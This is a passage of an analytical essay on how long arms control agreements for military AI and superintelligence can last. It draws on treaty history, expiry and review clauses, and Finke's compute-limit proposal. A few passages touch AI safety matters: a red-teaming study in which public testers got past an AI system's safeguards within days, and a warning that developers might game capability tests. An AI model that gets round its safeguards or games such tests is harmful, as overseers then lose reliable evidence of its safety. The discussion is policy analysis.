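Campaigners against autonomous weapons used the argument about defenders before the CCW's review conference in November 2026. In a joint statement four days before it opened, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Amnesty's Carolyn Horn urged governments to act before the systems "become entrenched in military practice". The organisations said the experts had done their work, because states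 had clarified the core issues over more than a decade of talks and the expert group's final report set out elements for an instrument. The conference instead gave the experts two more years.

Horn also cited growing reports that armed forces were already testing, integrating and deploying such weapons. These reports made the appeal more urgent, but they also suggest that the weapons already have some supporters. A protocol agreed in 2028 might pre-empt the weapons in some countries but come far too late to do so in others.

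Some potential defenders work outside the armed forces. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the leading AI laboratories as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave these companies in business, and a government that withdrew from the ban could turn to them for help. A compute limit would restrict the companies themselves, so an established industry would have reason to oppose it from the start.

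### The Uppsala study

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues, working with Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, try to support the argument for acting early with historical evidence. They examined 128 arms control treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021 and sorted them by how much oversight they provide. In the strictest group, an independent body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency can check what states report. Other treaties rely on states' own unchecked reports, or only let the parties raise concerns with each other. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the treaties, has no oversight.

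The team also found that states have almost stopped making agreements with independent verification. They concluded 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. Wan and colleagues attribute the 1990s boom to an unusual political moment when rivals trusted each other enough to cooperate and were vulnerable enough to need to. They think that moment has passed but a comparable one may be approaching for military AI, while the risks are visible and armies don't yet depend on the systems. They urge states to act before it passes.

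The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and its figures bear only indirectly on whether early agreements last. Wan and colleagues counted the agreements states made, but did not compare how long those with and without oversight lasted. The INF Treaty and New START had independent verification and have both ended, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none and is still in force despite Soviet cheating. The team also did not compare bans that came before a weapon with bans that came after it. The count does show that governments have recently had little interest in the kind of inspection that Coe and Vaynman's model requires once a weapon becomes valuable.

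In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that the right political moment for preventive agreements on AI will ever come, citing the Washington Naval Treaty as an example. The naval race went on for four years after the First World War despite its cost, and ended only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. If states negotiate because they are exhausted, they will seldom do so before a race has begun.

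### Defining what does not exist yet

A more practical weakness of early rules is that the people who write them have to describe a technology nobody has seen. The diplomats who outlawed poison gas in projectiles did not think of releasing it from canisters. With AI, the line between what a rule covers and what it doesn't is blurred from the start because, as Wan and colleagues point out, armed forces can use a model built for logistics or surveillance to choose targets.

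A compute limit is less precise than it looks because, as Scher and colleagues admit, nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the resulting system is dangerous. They deliberately chose a low limit for that reason. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If this continued, in a little over four years a developer could use less than 10^22 FLOP to match what takes 10^24 today, and the draft requires no approval for a run that small. A single discovery can also bring nearly two years of such progress at once. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

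The draft therefore restricts research on better algorithms as well. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could manage this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But deciding which research is forbidden takes judgement, unlike checking a limit on the number of operations, and a state that wants to evade the agreement will exploit that ambiguity. Waiting would give negotiators more information for writing a rule, but it would also allow more people to become invested in keeping the weapon.

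### Making a weapon disreputable

A rule may also change how people see a weapon. The best-known work on this is by the political scientists Nina Tannenwald and Richard Price. Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, because it fought several wars against opponents that had none. She argues that a taboo developed, and officials came to see using the bomb as something a civilised country doesn't do. Price argues that the early attempt to outlaw gas shells helped mark gas as a separate and illegitimate kind of weapon, even though the ban failed in the First World War.

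In the illustration, stigma would raise the exit cost. If that cost rises from 2 to 10, the point at which the state leaves moves from 5.3 to about 9.5. Unlike a penalty written into a treaty, stigma might grow as the weapon improves, if each use causes new outrage.

Wan and colleagues believe something like this has happened with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In 2007 a group of states grew tired of vetoes in the CCW and began separate talks, the Oslo Process. They agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and let civil society groups take part. According to Wan and colleagues, 111 states signed the resulting convention and using the weapon now damages its user's reputation, though they don't measure how much. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions openly.

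A sceptic would say that people come to see a weapon as immoral only after armies have found it disappointing and governments have given it up with little loss. On this view, states gave up gas and kept nuclear weapons because gas was less useful. The ban on blinding lasers raises the same dispute. Tannenwald's case is harder for the sceptic to explain, since nobody thinks nuclear weapons are useless. But the nuclear taboo applies to their use, and the states that have them have continued to rely on them for deterrence.

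Autonomous weapons may be difficult to stigmatise because their effects look much like those of other weapons. Gas injuries show what weapon was used, but a strike chosen by software may leave no sign that software was involved. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and the Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that blamed a targeting failure in which the Pentagon's AI-driven Maven system processed old data that still classed the school as a military compound. Maven is an intelligence platform, and an out-of-date paper file could have led to the same strike.

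### A prize that could destroy the winner

Advocates of limits on superintelligence argue that if nobody knows how to control such a system, a state that leaves the agreement and builds one endangers itself along with everyone else. This argument hardly applies to drones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists loss of control as one of three dangers of racing, along with losing the race and straining nuclear stability. Scher and colleagues base their whole proposal on the danger of losing control.

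Environmental treaties offer a limited precedent. Young's *The politics of international regime formation* notes that acid rain was easier to negotiate over in Europe than in North America because some European countries, such as West Germany, were both major producers and major victims of it.

A second small model, again invented for illustration, shows what the argument needs. Let p be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, whoever builds it, and H the loss if it does. If it doesn't, the builder gains W and the other state loses D. Let r be the chance that the rival will build it even if this state keeps to the agreement. The state does best to stay if

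p·H·(1 − r) ≥ (1 − p)(W + r·D)

The left side is the danger that the state avoids by staying, and the right side is what it gives up. If W and D are 1 and H is 20, a state that is certain its rival will not build the system stays as long as it puts the chance of catastrophe at about 5 per cent or more. If it puts that chance at 10 per cent, it leaves only when it thinks the rival is more than about 38 per cent likely to build the system anyway.

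If the state is sure that the rival will go ahead, r is 1 and the left side is zero. The catastrophe then threatens the state whether or not it races, so its choice affects only who wins if things go well, and it races. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has explained his own part in the race in roughly these terms. A shared danger therefore lowers the standard that verification has to meet but doesn't remove the need for it.

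*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches compatible results with a more elaborate model of a leading state and a laggard. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful losing control has to be for a mutual pause to be stable. Moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither side can be sure that there is a race to win. If both are confident that it can be built and neither considers catastrophe bad enough to hold back, they race, the laggard out of desperation and the leader out of self-confidence.

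The argument is weakest on whether governments believe the risk is high enough. Many experts would put it above the 5 per cent threshold. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. But governments decide whether to leave a treaty, and Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which excludes the possibility that everybody loses.

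Finke assumes that the parties to a limit on the most capable AI would share the belief in danger, partly because leading figures in both countries signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, and partly because states would be unlikely to negotiate such a limit without that belief. But the signatures of researchers and executives don't commit a government. The second reason holds when the agreement is signed, but the belief also has to survive changes of leadership and, more awkwardly, progress in safety research. If such research cuts the chance of catastrophe in the model from 10 per cent to 4, the state now leaves even if it trusts its rival completely, although a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe is still enormous.

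### Telling the explanations apart

Each of these mechanisms could explain why an agreement has lasted, and so could the selection effect. When an agreement comes under strain is more informative. If it depended on the veil of uncertainty about who would lead, strain should appear when one state pulls clearly ahead, perhaps years before the weapon is ready. If it held because the weapon had no established defenders, the states that cheat or leave should mostly be those that already had a programme when they signed, and their research budgets should rise before they leave. An agreement based on shared danger should weaken after reassuring news about safety, or after signs that a rival is cheating.

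The strongest evidence that stigma restrains the use of a weapon would be archival records of commanders asking for a weapon they expected to work and leaders refusing because using it would damage the country's reputation. Concealment and denial by states that do use the weapon would also suggest stigma, but less strongly, since those states may also be trying to avoid retaliation. If the archives show that no commander ever asked for the weapon, its lack of military value would be enough to explain why it wasn't used.

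There is no superintelligence treaty to study, but governments can already show whether they believe the technology is dangerous. A state that believes this should be willing to give something up to reduce the danger, for example by holding back a system it could have used or by letting foreign inspectors see how it trains its models. Warnings in speeches are weaker evidence, because a government that is behind in AI would issue them whether or not it believed them.

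## The case that expiry, review and adjustment clauses decide the outcome

A third group of scholars starts with the wording of the treaty, which the pessimists and the supporters of early agreements both say little about. Negotiators choose how long an agreement will last, who may change it and what a party must do to leave. On this view, an agreement that can't be adjusted will fail.

### How a way out can lead states to promise more

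A government that won't accept a permanent commitment may still accept one that lasts ten years or includes a right to withdraw. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, argues that exit clauses work as insurance. They limit what a state loses if a treaty turns out badly, so more states join, and those that join may accept stricter obligations. But if leaving is too easy, states will leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Their partners will expect this and invest less in the agreement. For example, a country won't dismantle its data centres if it thinks its rivals may withdraw from a compute limit next year.

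Forbidding exit doesn't stop states from leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union left the World Health Organization, although neither organisation's founding treaty provided for withdrawal. Helfer notes that such states came back within a few years, and that everyone then agreed to treat the absence as a pause. A temporary absence would do more damage to an arms agreement, since a state that returns after three years may still have the weapons it built while it was out.

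The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has worked out when a fixed term suits states better than a permanent commitment. Her *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains but learn from experience. They can commit now if they know they will renegotiate later. Her *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) treats the end date as insurance, which states should want more when the future is uncertain and they dislike risk, and less when it is burdensome.

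A small calculation, invented for illustration and much simpler than Koremenos's models, shows what is at stake in choosing the term. Suppose each renegotiation costs K, and a bargain that is t years old costs its parties s·t a year because it no longer fits the facts. If they renegotiate every T years, the average yearly cost is

K/T + sT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2K/s). With K at 8 and s at 1, the best term is four years. If the world starts to change four times as fast, the best term falls to two years. It doesn't fall to one, because the parties also have to pay for the extra rounds of negotiation.

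Koremenos's favourite example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares permanently, while African growers expected to expand. Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the dispute would have been intractable without a fixed term. The exporters could accept quotas that would soon come up for renegotiation, and they changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Power was shifting between the parties, as in Fearon's account of why states fight, but they adjusted the agreement and kept it going.

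Koremenos counts the end of the coffee agreements as a success because Latin American economies had diversified and the United States had won the Cold War. The United States had supported the cartel to keep its neighbours out of the Soviet camp. But the end of the quotas in 1989 hurt exporters, because prices then fell sharply. Renegotiation could adapt the agreements to changes in the market, but it couldn't give the United States a new reason to take part.

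Her statistical evidence comes from a random sample of 234 agreements. Her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016) reports that over 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had an end date. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* puts the figure for security treaties at about half, with an average term of five years. Across all 234 agreements, states used end dates more often when the future was uncertain, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence about what negotiators choose, but weaker evidence that fixed terms make cooperation last, because it doesn't compare how similar agreements fared with and without them.

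Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, defend a different device, the escape clause, which lets a state suspend its obligations for a while without leaving the agreement. Under the postwar trade rules, a government under intense pressure from a domestic industry could temporarily bring back protection if it compensated the exporters it hurt or accepted equivalent retaliation. This penalty is essential to the argument, because governments will use the clause all the time if there is no penalty and will abandon the agreement if the penalty is too heavy.

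Suppose a government's yearly benefit from breaking a rule is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and it loses 7 if it quits the agreement. If the penalty for using the escape clause is 1, the government breaks the rule in nine years out of ten. If the penalty is 6, it breaks the rule in four years out of ten and remains a member. If the penalty is 9, it never uses the clause, but it has a 30 per cent chance of quitting in any given year.

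Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. Fearon had pointed out that states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for a long time, and a chance to depart from the terms later gives them less reason to do so. Rosendorff and Milner also think end dates and planned renegotiations are more burdensome than escape clauses, so the two schools of thought on flexibility recommend different things.

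The escape clauses used in trade agreements transfer poorly to weapons. A government can lift a tariff when a bad year is over, and its partners are roughly where they started. It can't undo what its engineers have learned, and a weapon that has become useful usually stays useful. Rosendorff and Milner observe that the SALT agreements on nuclear arms had no such clause. A temporary escape might work for rules on how armies use AI, because armies can resume obeying them. It would work much less well for a limit on AI training, because a state could use its one permitted exception to build the system the agreement was meant to prevent.

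### A fixed term and a renewal decision

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most important arms agreement to have gone through a renewal decision. The first American draft, in 1965, had no end date. West Germany and Italy objected that a permanent treaty might leave their industries behind in a technology nobody could predict. The Italian delegate Roberto Caracciolo warned against putting future generations in an "iron corset", which might burst if they couldn't adjust it.

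Italy proposed a term for the Non-Proliferation Treaty that would renew automatically unless a state chose to leave, and Germany wanted a term of five to ten years. The Soviet Union refused to let states leave so easily. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide by majority "whether the Treaty shall continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for one or more fixed periods. Onderco cites the explanation that they chose 25 years because the nuclear age was barely that old.

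By the 1995 conference, the European allies no longer objected. Onderco attributes this partly to American military help and security guarantees, and partly to changing European views of nuclear weapons. Opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, many of which complained that the nuclear powers had not disarmed. Some states preferred a series of fixed periods. In the "red-light" version, each new period would begin unless the parties voted to stop, and in the "green-light" version it would begin only if they voted to continue. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, and also adopted disarmament commitments, a stronger review process and a resolution on the Middle East.

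As the theory predicts, the end date reassured governments that would not bind themselves for ever, and they later dropped their objections. But renewal was also easier by then, because the states that had worried most in 1968 had found other protection and no longer wanted the bomb. They didn't have to give up something they had come to need. An AI agreement might reach its renewal date just as its members began to want the technology most.

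New START had a more restrictive clause. The treaty ran for ten years, and the two presidents could extend it by at most five, which they did in full in 2021. Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired, so the clause didn't cause the breakdown. But with no extension left, the parties would have needed a new treaty to restore the legal limits after it expired, even if relations had suddenly improved.

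### Review conferences

A review clause requires the parties to meet and consider whether a treaty still works, but it doesn't put the treaty's survival to a vote. Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention called for a conference five years after the convention entered into force, or sooner if a majority of parties asked. The review had to take account of "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". The article required only one conference, but the parties have kept holding them, usually about every five years.

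These conferences have kept the ban up to date without changing its text. In 1986 the parties declared that it covered artificial agents as well as natural ones, so a state couldn't claim that genetic engineering had created a loophole. They could do this fairly easily because the convention forbids agents according to their purpose and contains no numerical threshold that could go out of date. That year they also agreed to exchange information about laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The reviews did not uncover the secret Soviet programme, which continued through the early conferences. In 2001 the parties suspended their conference for a year after the United States tried to end the negotiations on an inspection system.

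Reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have become harder to conclude. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that a dispute between the United States and Iran blocked agreement in 2026, and that Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant did so in 2022. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, believes the failures have damaged the treaty's credibility but finds that rhetorical support for it remains strong.

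A treaty can therefore survive failed reviews, but that helps only if its rules don't urgently need changing. When every party has a veto, a dispute over a war can block a decision on technology. A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness unless negotiators gave it a different voting rule.

### Changing the limits without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a more powerful clause. Article 2(9) lets the parties adjust the timetable for restricting chemicals already on the list. If they try to reach consensus and fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Since 1990 that majority has had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. An adjustment normally binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notification, and it doesn't need to be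 ratified. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The parties used this power quickly. The original protocol would have halved industrial countries' use of CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, so the parties have recent evidence when they vote. A state that can't accept an adjustment may leave on a year's notice, but according to Finke, none has.

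Chemical companies were finding substitutes, so each round of cuts under the Montreal Protocol was easier to accept than it would have been a few years earlier. A weapons agreement would lack this advantage, because restraint gets harder over time when the weapon is useful. Great powers are also unlikely to let a majority of other states set their military limits. A compute agreement would still need some similar way to adjust its limits, because the members would have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

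### Limits that loosen when outsiders build

The naval treaties of the 1930s addressed the fear of a rival outside the agreement. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. Article 21, known as the escalator clause, let a party exceed its limit if it judged that an outsider's new ships threatened its security. That party had to say how much it would add and why, and the other two could then make proportionate increases. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

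Japan left the talks that produced the next treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose. The Americans had waited and put 16-inch guns on their next battleships. Britain needed its ships sooner and had already ordered 14-inch guns to fit the stricter limit, so it ended up with smaller guns than the Americans.

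In 1938 Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships above the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. The three parties treated that refusal as sufficient reason to raise the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact building ships of more than 60,000 tons. The escalator clauses kept the members consulting each other until war broke out in 1939, and without those clauses the treaty would probably have collapsed sooner. But by 1939 the limits allowed nearly everything the members wanted to build, so the treaty had lasted partly because it restricted them less.

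An AI agreement could include a similar clause in case a country outside it starts to catch up. Instead of withdrawing, members could raise the compute limit by a stated amount, tell each other why and keep the inspections. They could also follow the 1938 precedent and treat an outsider's refusal to admit inspectors as grounds for an increase. The clause would suit ordinary military competition better than AI that its builder can't control. If training above the limit might lead to catastrophe, a second country doing it would make everyone less safe.

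### Finke's terms for a limit on AI

Finke gives the most detailed proposal for how an AI agreement should loosen or end. The proposal assumes that the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used in training, and that a few states outside the agreement have some ability to catch up. It also assumes that no member can switch off another's data centres, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations.

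Finke judges possible relaxation conditions by four criteria. An accurate condition is met only when the danger has really fallen. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. A good condition also preserves sovereignty, by leaving governments a way out if they change their minds, and it has precedents in other treaties. Finke puts accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and gives these ratings:

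| Way of loosening or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
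| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the condition to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit is an inaccurate test of safety because it expires whether or not AI has become safer. Counting incidents is more informative, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately, and a period without incidents under restrictions doesn't prove that unrestricted systems would be safe. If the members agreed to relax the limits once they had created a joint AI project, any state whose participation was essential could keep the limits in force by staying out.

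Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, gets a high rating for accuracy. Members could ask a council of experts whether the risk of catastrophe had fallen far enough, though governments might reject the council's answer if they weighed unemployment or catastrophe differently from the experts. Members could also set narrower technical goals, such as AI systems with mathematically proven safety properties or a model whose outputs researchers could fully explain, but Finke doesn't recommend any one of these goals.

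The recommended agreement would impose the limits now and leave the conditions for lifting them until later. It would run for five years while a new organisation drew up those conditions, which would have to cover AI systems beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest builder has taken to complete a data centre for frontier AI.

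Finke takes the two-stage idea from the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed states to research and left the limits to the Montreal Protocol. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine such framework conventions as a model for AI more generally. They warn that many have been ineffective and recommend including firm obligations from the start where states already agree. Finke's scheme does this, since the compute limit would apply from the first day.

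The scheme has two weaknesses. Finke treats accuracy as the most important criterion but gives the recommended approach no rating for it, because nobody can judge conditions that don't exist yet. The voting rule also favours a member that wants the limits to end. That member can reject the organisation's conditions, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to lapse. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members decide if unanimity seems unattainable. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly let a majority decide, but in an AI agreement, a majority that excluded the United States or China would achieve little.

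### Review intervals and the pace of AI

A draft treaty against superintelligence, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, provides for a review conference every three years. *Article XIV*, which covers revision and review, uses much the same language as the Biological Weapons Convention but leaves out the instruction to consider new science and the right of a majority to call the first conference early. An amendment needs every party's acceptance, but if the treaty's executive council recommends it, a party's silence for 90 days counts as acceptance.

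Between conferences, a majority of the executive council can approve changes to technical definitions and methods. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's power of adjustment, and it matters more than the conferences because AI changes so much in three years. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take a human. The table shows how much that length would grow between reviews if it doubled every four or seven months.

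| Interval | Doublings at four months each | Growth | Growth if each doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 8 times | about 3 times |
| 2 years (Finke's extension) | 6 | 64 times | about 11 times |
| 3 years (draft treaty's reviews) | 9 | 512 times | about 35 times |
| 5 years (Finke's term; Article XII) | 15 | 32,768 times | about 380 times |

At the faster pace, if AI systems could manage one-hour tasks when the parties signed, they would manage tasks of about three working months by a three-year review and about 16 working years after five years. An extrapolation over 15 doublings is not very reliable, but even at the slower pace, the reviewers would face a very different technology from the one the negotiators knew.

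A working compute limit would slow this growth. If the only gains came from better algorithms, and these kept cutting the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, then after three years a run at the cap would match a present-day run with 27 times the computing power, and after five years one with 243 times. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave companies free to improve the underlying AI at full speed, so it would need more frequent reviews than a compute limit, even though the compute limit is the more ambitious agreement.

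More frequent conferences help only up to a point. By the earlier formula, if an ordinary security treaty should be reviewed every five years and AI makes a bargain out of date nine times as fast, the best interval between conferences is about 20 months. Diplomats who meet for four weeks every five years and still fail to agree on a document are unlikely to do better by meeting every 20 months, so a smaller body with the power to adjust technical limits would have to make the frequent changes.

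### Reviews triggered by what AI can do

The parties could also tie reviews to measured capability. A review would start when any system passed an agreed test, such as carrying out a cyberattack of a certain difficulty without human help. The parties would avoid pointless conferences if progress was slow, and they wouldn't have to wait for a date chosen years earlier if it was fast.

Each candidate for running the tests has drawbacks. The companies that build the systems know them best but would lose money if a result led to tighter limits. A government could test its own country's models, but its rivals would suspect it of hiding a military advantage. An international body would be more credible if it had access to the most capable systems, including those in military use. States would probably resist giving it that access, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman describe.

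Each party could also be allowed to trigger a review, without a rival's consent, by publishing its own evidence about any system it could examine. After a false alarm, the others would only have had to attend a meeting. This trigger would work for products on public sale but would miss secret military systems, which would worry governments most.

Tests can also give false reassurance. Finke describes an experiment from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) in which people tried to get past an AI system's safeguards. In about 3,000 hours of testing, nobody found a way to get harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. An agreement that relaxed its limits after 3,000 hours without a complete failure would have relaxed them too early. Companies that stood to gain from looser limits would also have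 every reason to focus on passing the test rather than on making their systems safe. Using a test result to start a review is therefore safer than using it to loosen a limit automatically.

### Does an expiry date schedule the exit?

The main objection to fixed terms is that everyone knows when to prepare for the agreement to end. In the earlier illustration, the yearly gain needed to make a state leave fell from 5.3 to 2.2 when both sides expected the agreement to end in five years. The balloon declaration of 1899 lapsed in a similar way. Finke acknowledges that AI developers who expected no renewal would use the last years of a limit to get ready. A renewal date would also give companies an obvious time to lobby governments.

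But the threshold fell to 2.2 because both sides were certain the agreement would end. If they think there is an 80 per cent chance of renewal, after which the agreement would last indefinitely, the threshold is about 4.7, and at even odds it is about 3.8. An expiry date therefore does serious damage when the parties already doubt they will renew, but fairly little when they expect to.

Supporters of flexible treaties also answer that a rigid treaty ends too, but on a date nobody knows. When the weapon becomes valuable enough, a state leaves, and the others have no replacement ready. Suppose leaving would bring a state 6 a year, which is above the 5.3 threshold for leaving. The parties might instead permit everyone a limited version of the weapon, so that leaving brought only 4. If the permitted competition did a quarter as much harm as a full race, the state would have less to lose by leaving,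 and the threshold would drop to about 4.25. The state would still stay, but by a narrow margin.

This reply assumes there is a looser bargain that both sides prefer to no agreement. The ABM Treaty casts doubt on that assumption. It provided for a review every five years, and in 1974 the parties amended it to cut the number of permitted defence sites from two to one. Around 2000 the United States sought changes that would allow a limited national missile defence. Russia refused, and the United States withdrew, even though the treaty had procedures for adjusting its terms.

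Negotiators can reduce the harm an expiry date does by choosing what happens if the parties fail to agree. Under Finke's terms the limits would end, but under the red-light extension that some states considered in 1995, they would continue unless a majority voted to stop them. A single government that wanted to end them would then have to withdraw openly and give its reasons. That government might refuse to sign an agreement with this default, and negotiators began offering end dates because of that problem.

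## Limits that ended when the weapon became useful

If the pessimists are right, a limit should hold while the weapon is useless and end soon after some government expects to gain from the weapon. Four agreements seem to fit this pattern: the Hague declarations on balloons, the 1899 declaration on gas shells, the submarine rules of the 1930s and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. All four failed, so they are no guide to how often limits fail, but their histories can show whether they ended because the weapon became useful or for some other reason.

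### Bombs from balloons

When Russia proposed a permanent ban on bombing from the air at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, nobody had yet found a useful way to do it. Austria had tried fifty years earlier, sending small balloons loaded with explosives over besieged Venice, but the wind carried some back to the Austrian lines. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, suspects that Russia had a selfish motive, since its attempts to build a steerable airship had failed while others were succeeding.

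A sub-committee voted for the permanent ban on dropping bombs from balloons. In the full committee Captain William Crozier, an American ordnance officer, moved to limit it to five years. He argued that a free balloon drifts with the wind, so its bombs may hit people who have nothing to do with the fighting, without any advantage to the attacker. But if inventors learned to steer balloons, he said, an attacker could aim at the points that mattered and spare the rest. Crozier told the delegates that they were "without experience in the use of arms whose employment we propose to prohibit forever". The Russian delegate asked for at least ten years, then gave way to make the vote unanimous.

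Later writers disagreed about Crozier's role. The international lawyer A. Pearce Higgins credited him with a "strenuous attempt" to make the ban permanent, while Royse called the American delegation perhaps the most active opponent of permanence. The evidence favours Royse. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (Holls 1900), which draws on the American delegation's reports, records that the committee adopted the five-year limit on Crozier's motion. But Crozier was not the only opponent of a permanent ban. Britain, France and Romania had voted against one, and Royse found that the German delegate had raised the idea of a five-year period before Crozier did.

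The same delegates treated working weapons differently. Holls reports that they rejected limits on more powerful gunpowder, new high explosives and better field guns. When they voted on whether to forgo automatic rifles, which inventors had developed but no army had yet adopted, Russia was the only great power in favour. Crozier said the United States did not think limits on military inventions helped the cause of peace.

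The resulting five-year ban, *Declaration (IV,1)* (1899), applied only to wars between its parties and stopped applying if a non-party joined the fighting. It was in force from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch government's list of parties in the Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan ratified it, but Britain is not on the list.

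Russia and Japan were both parties to the ban when they fought each other in 1904 and 1905, and neither bombed the other from the air. Royse points out that they had only unpowered balloons, which they kept tethered for observation. A balloon sent over enemy lines would almost certainly have been lost, so both countries complied fully without giving up a useful weapon.

By the second Hague conference, in 1907, France and Germany had military airships, and France had carried out bombing trials. Belgium proposed renewing the ban. According to a cable in the United Press Association's *The Peace Convention*, thirty powers supported the proposal in committee, five opposed it, including France and Russia, and nine abstained. Germany supported it only on the condition that everyone else agreed. Royse cites a German authority who regarded that condition as a polite refusal.

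Of the 44 states, 27 signed a new declaration, which was to last until the close of a third peace conference. France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign. Britain, which had not joined the first declaration, ratified the second in 1909. It had few airships and relied on a navy that could not stop them. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1910), a peer estimated that by 1911 Germany would have 25 state-owned or state-subsidised airships, France at least ten, Italy six and Russia five, while Britain would have no more than five, including private ones.

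The powers that refused the ban accepted a weaker rule. Article 25 of the Hague regulations on land warfare already prohibited bombarding undefended towns, and on a French proposal the conference added the words "by any means whatsoever". Armies could therefore bomb troops and defended towns from the air as freely as they shelled them. Italy had suggested lifting the ban for steerable balloons under military control, which would have kept it only for balloons that were useless as weapons.

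Four years later Italy became the first country to bomb from an aeroplane, when one of its pilots dropped small bombs by hand near Tripoli during its war with the Ottoman Empire. Italian airships later dropped bombs too. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey* (1912), an editorial comment in the American Journal of International Law, concluded that the declaration bound neither side because Italy had not signed it. Article 25 did bind both. The comment repeated an unconfirmed newspaper report that an airship's bomb had killed four non-combatants in the town of Zanzour. It also questioned whether Italy had signed the 1899 declaration, but the Dutch list shows that Italy ratified it, at a time when it could not yet bomb from the air. That ban had expired six years before the Italian bombing began.

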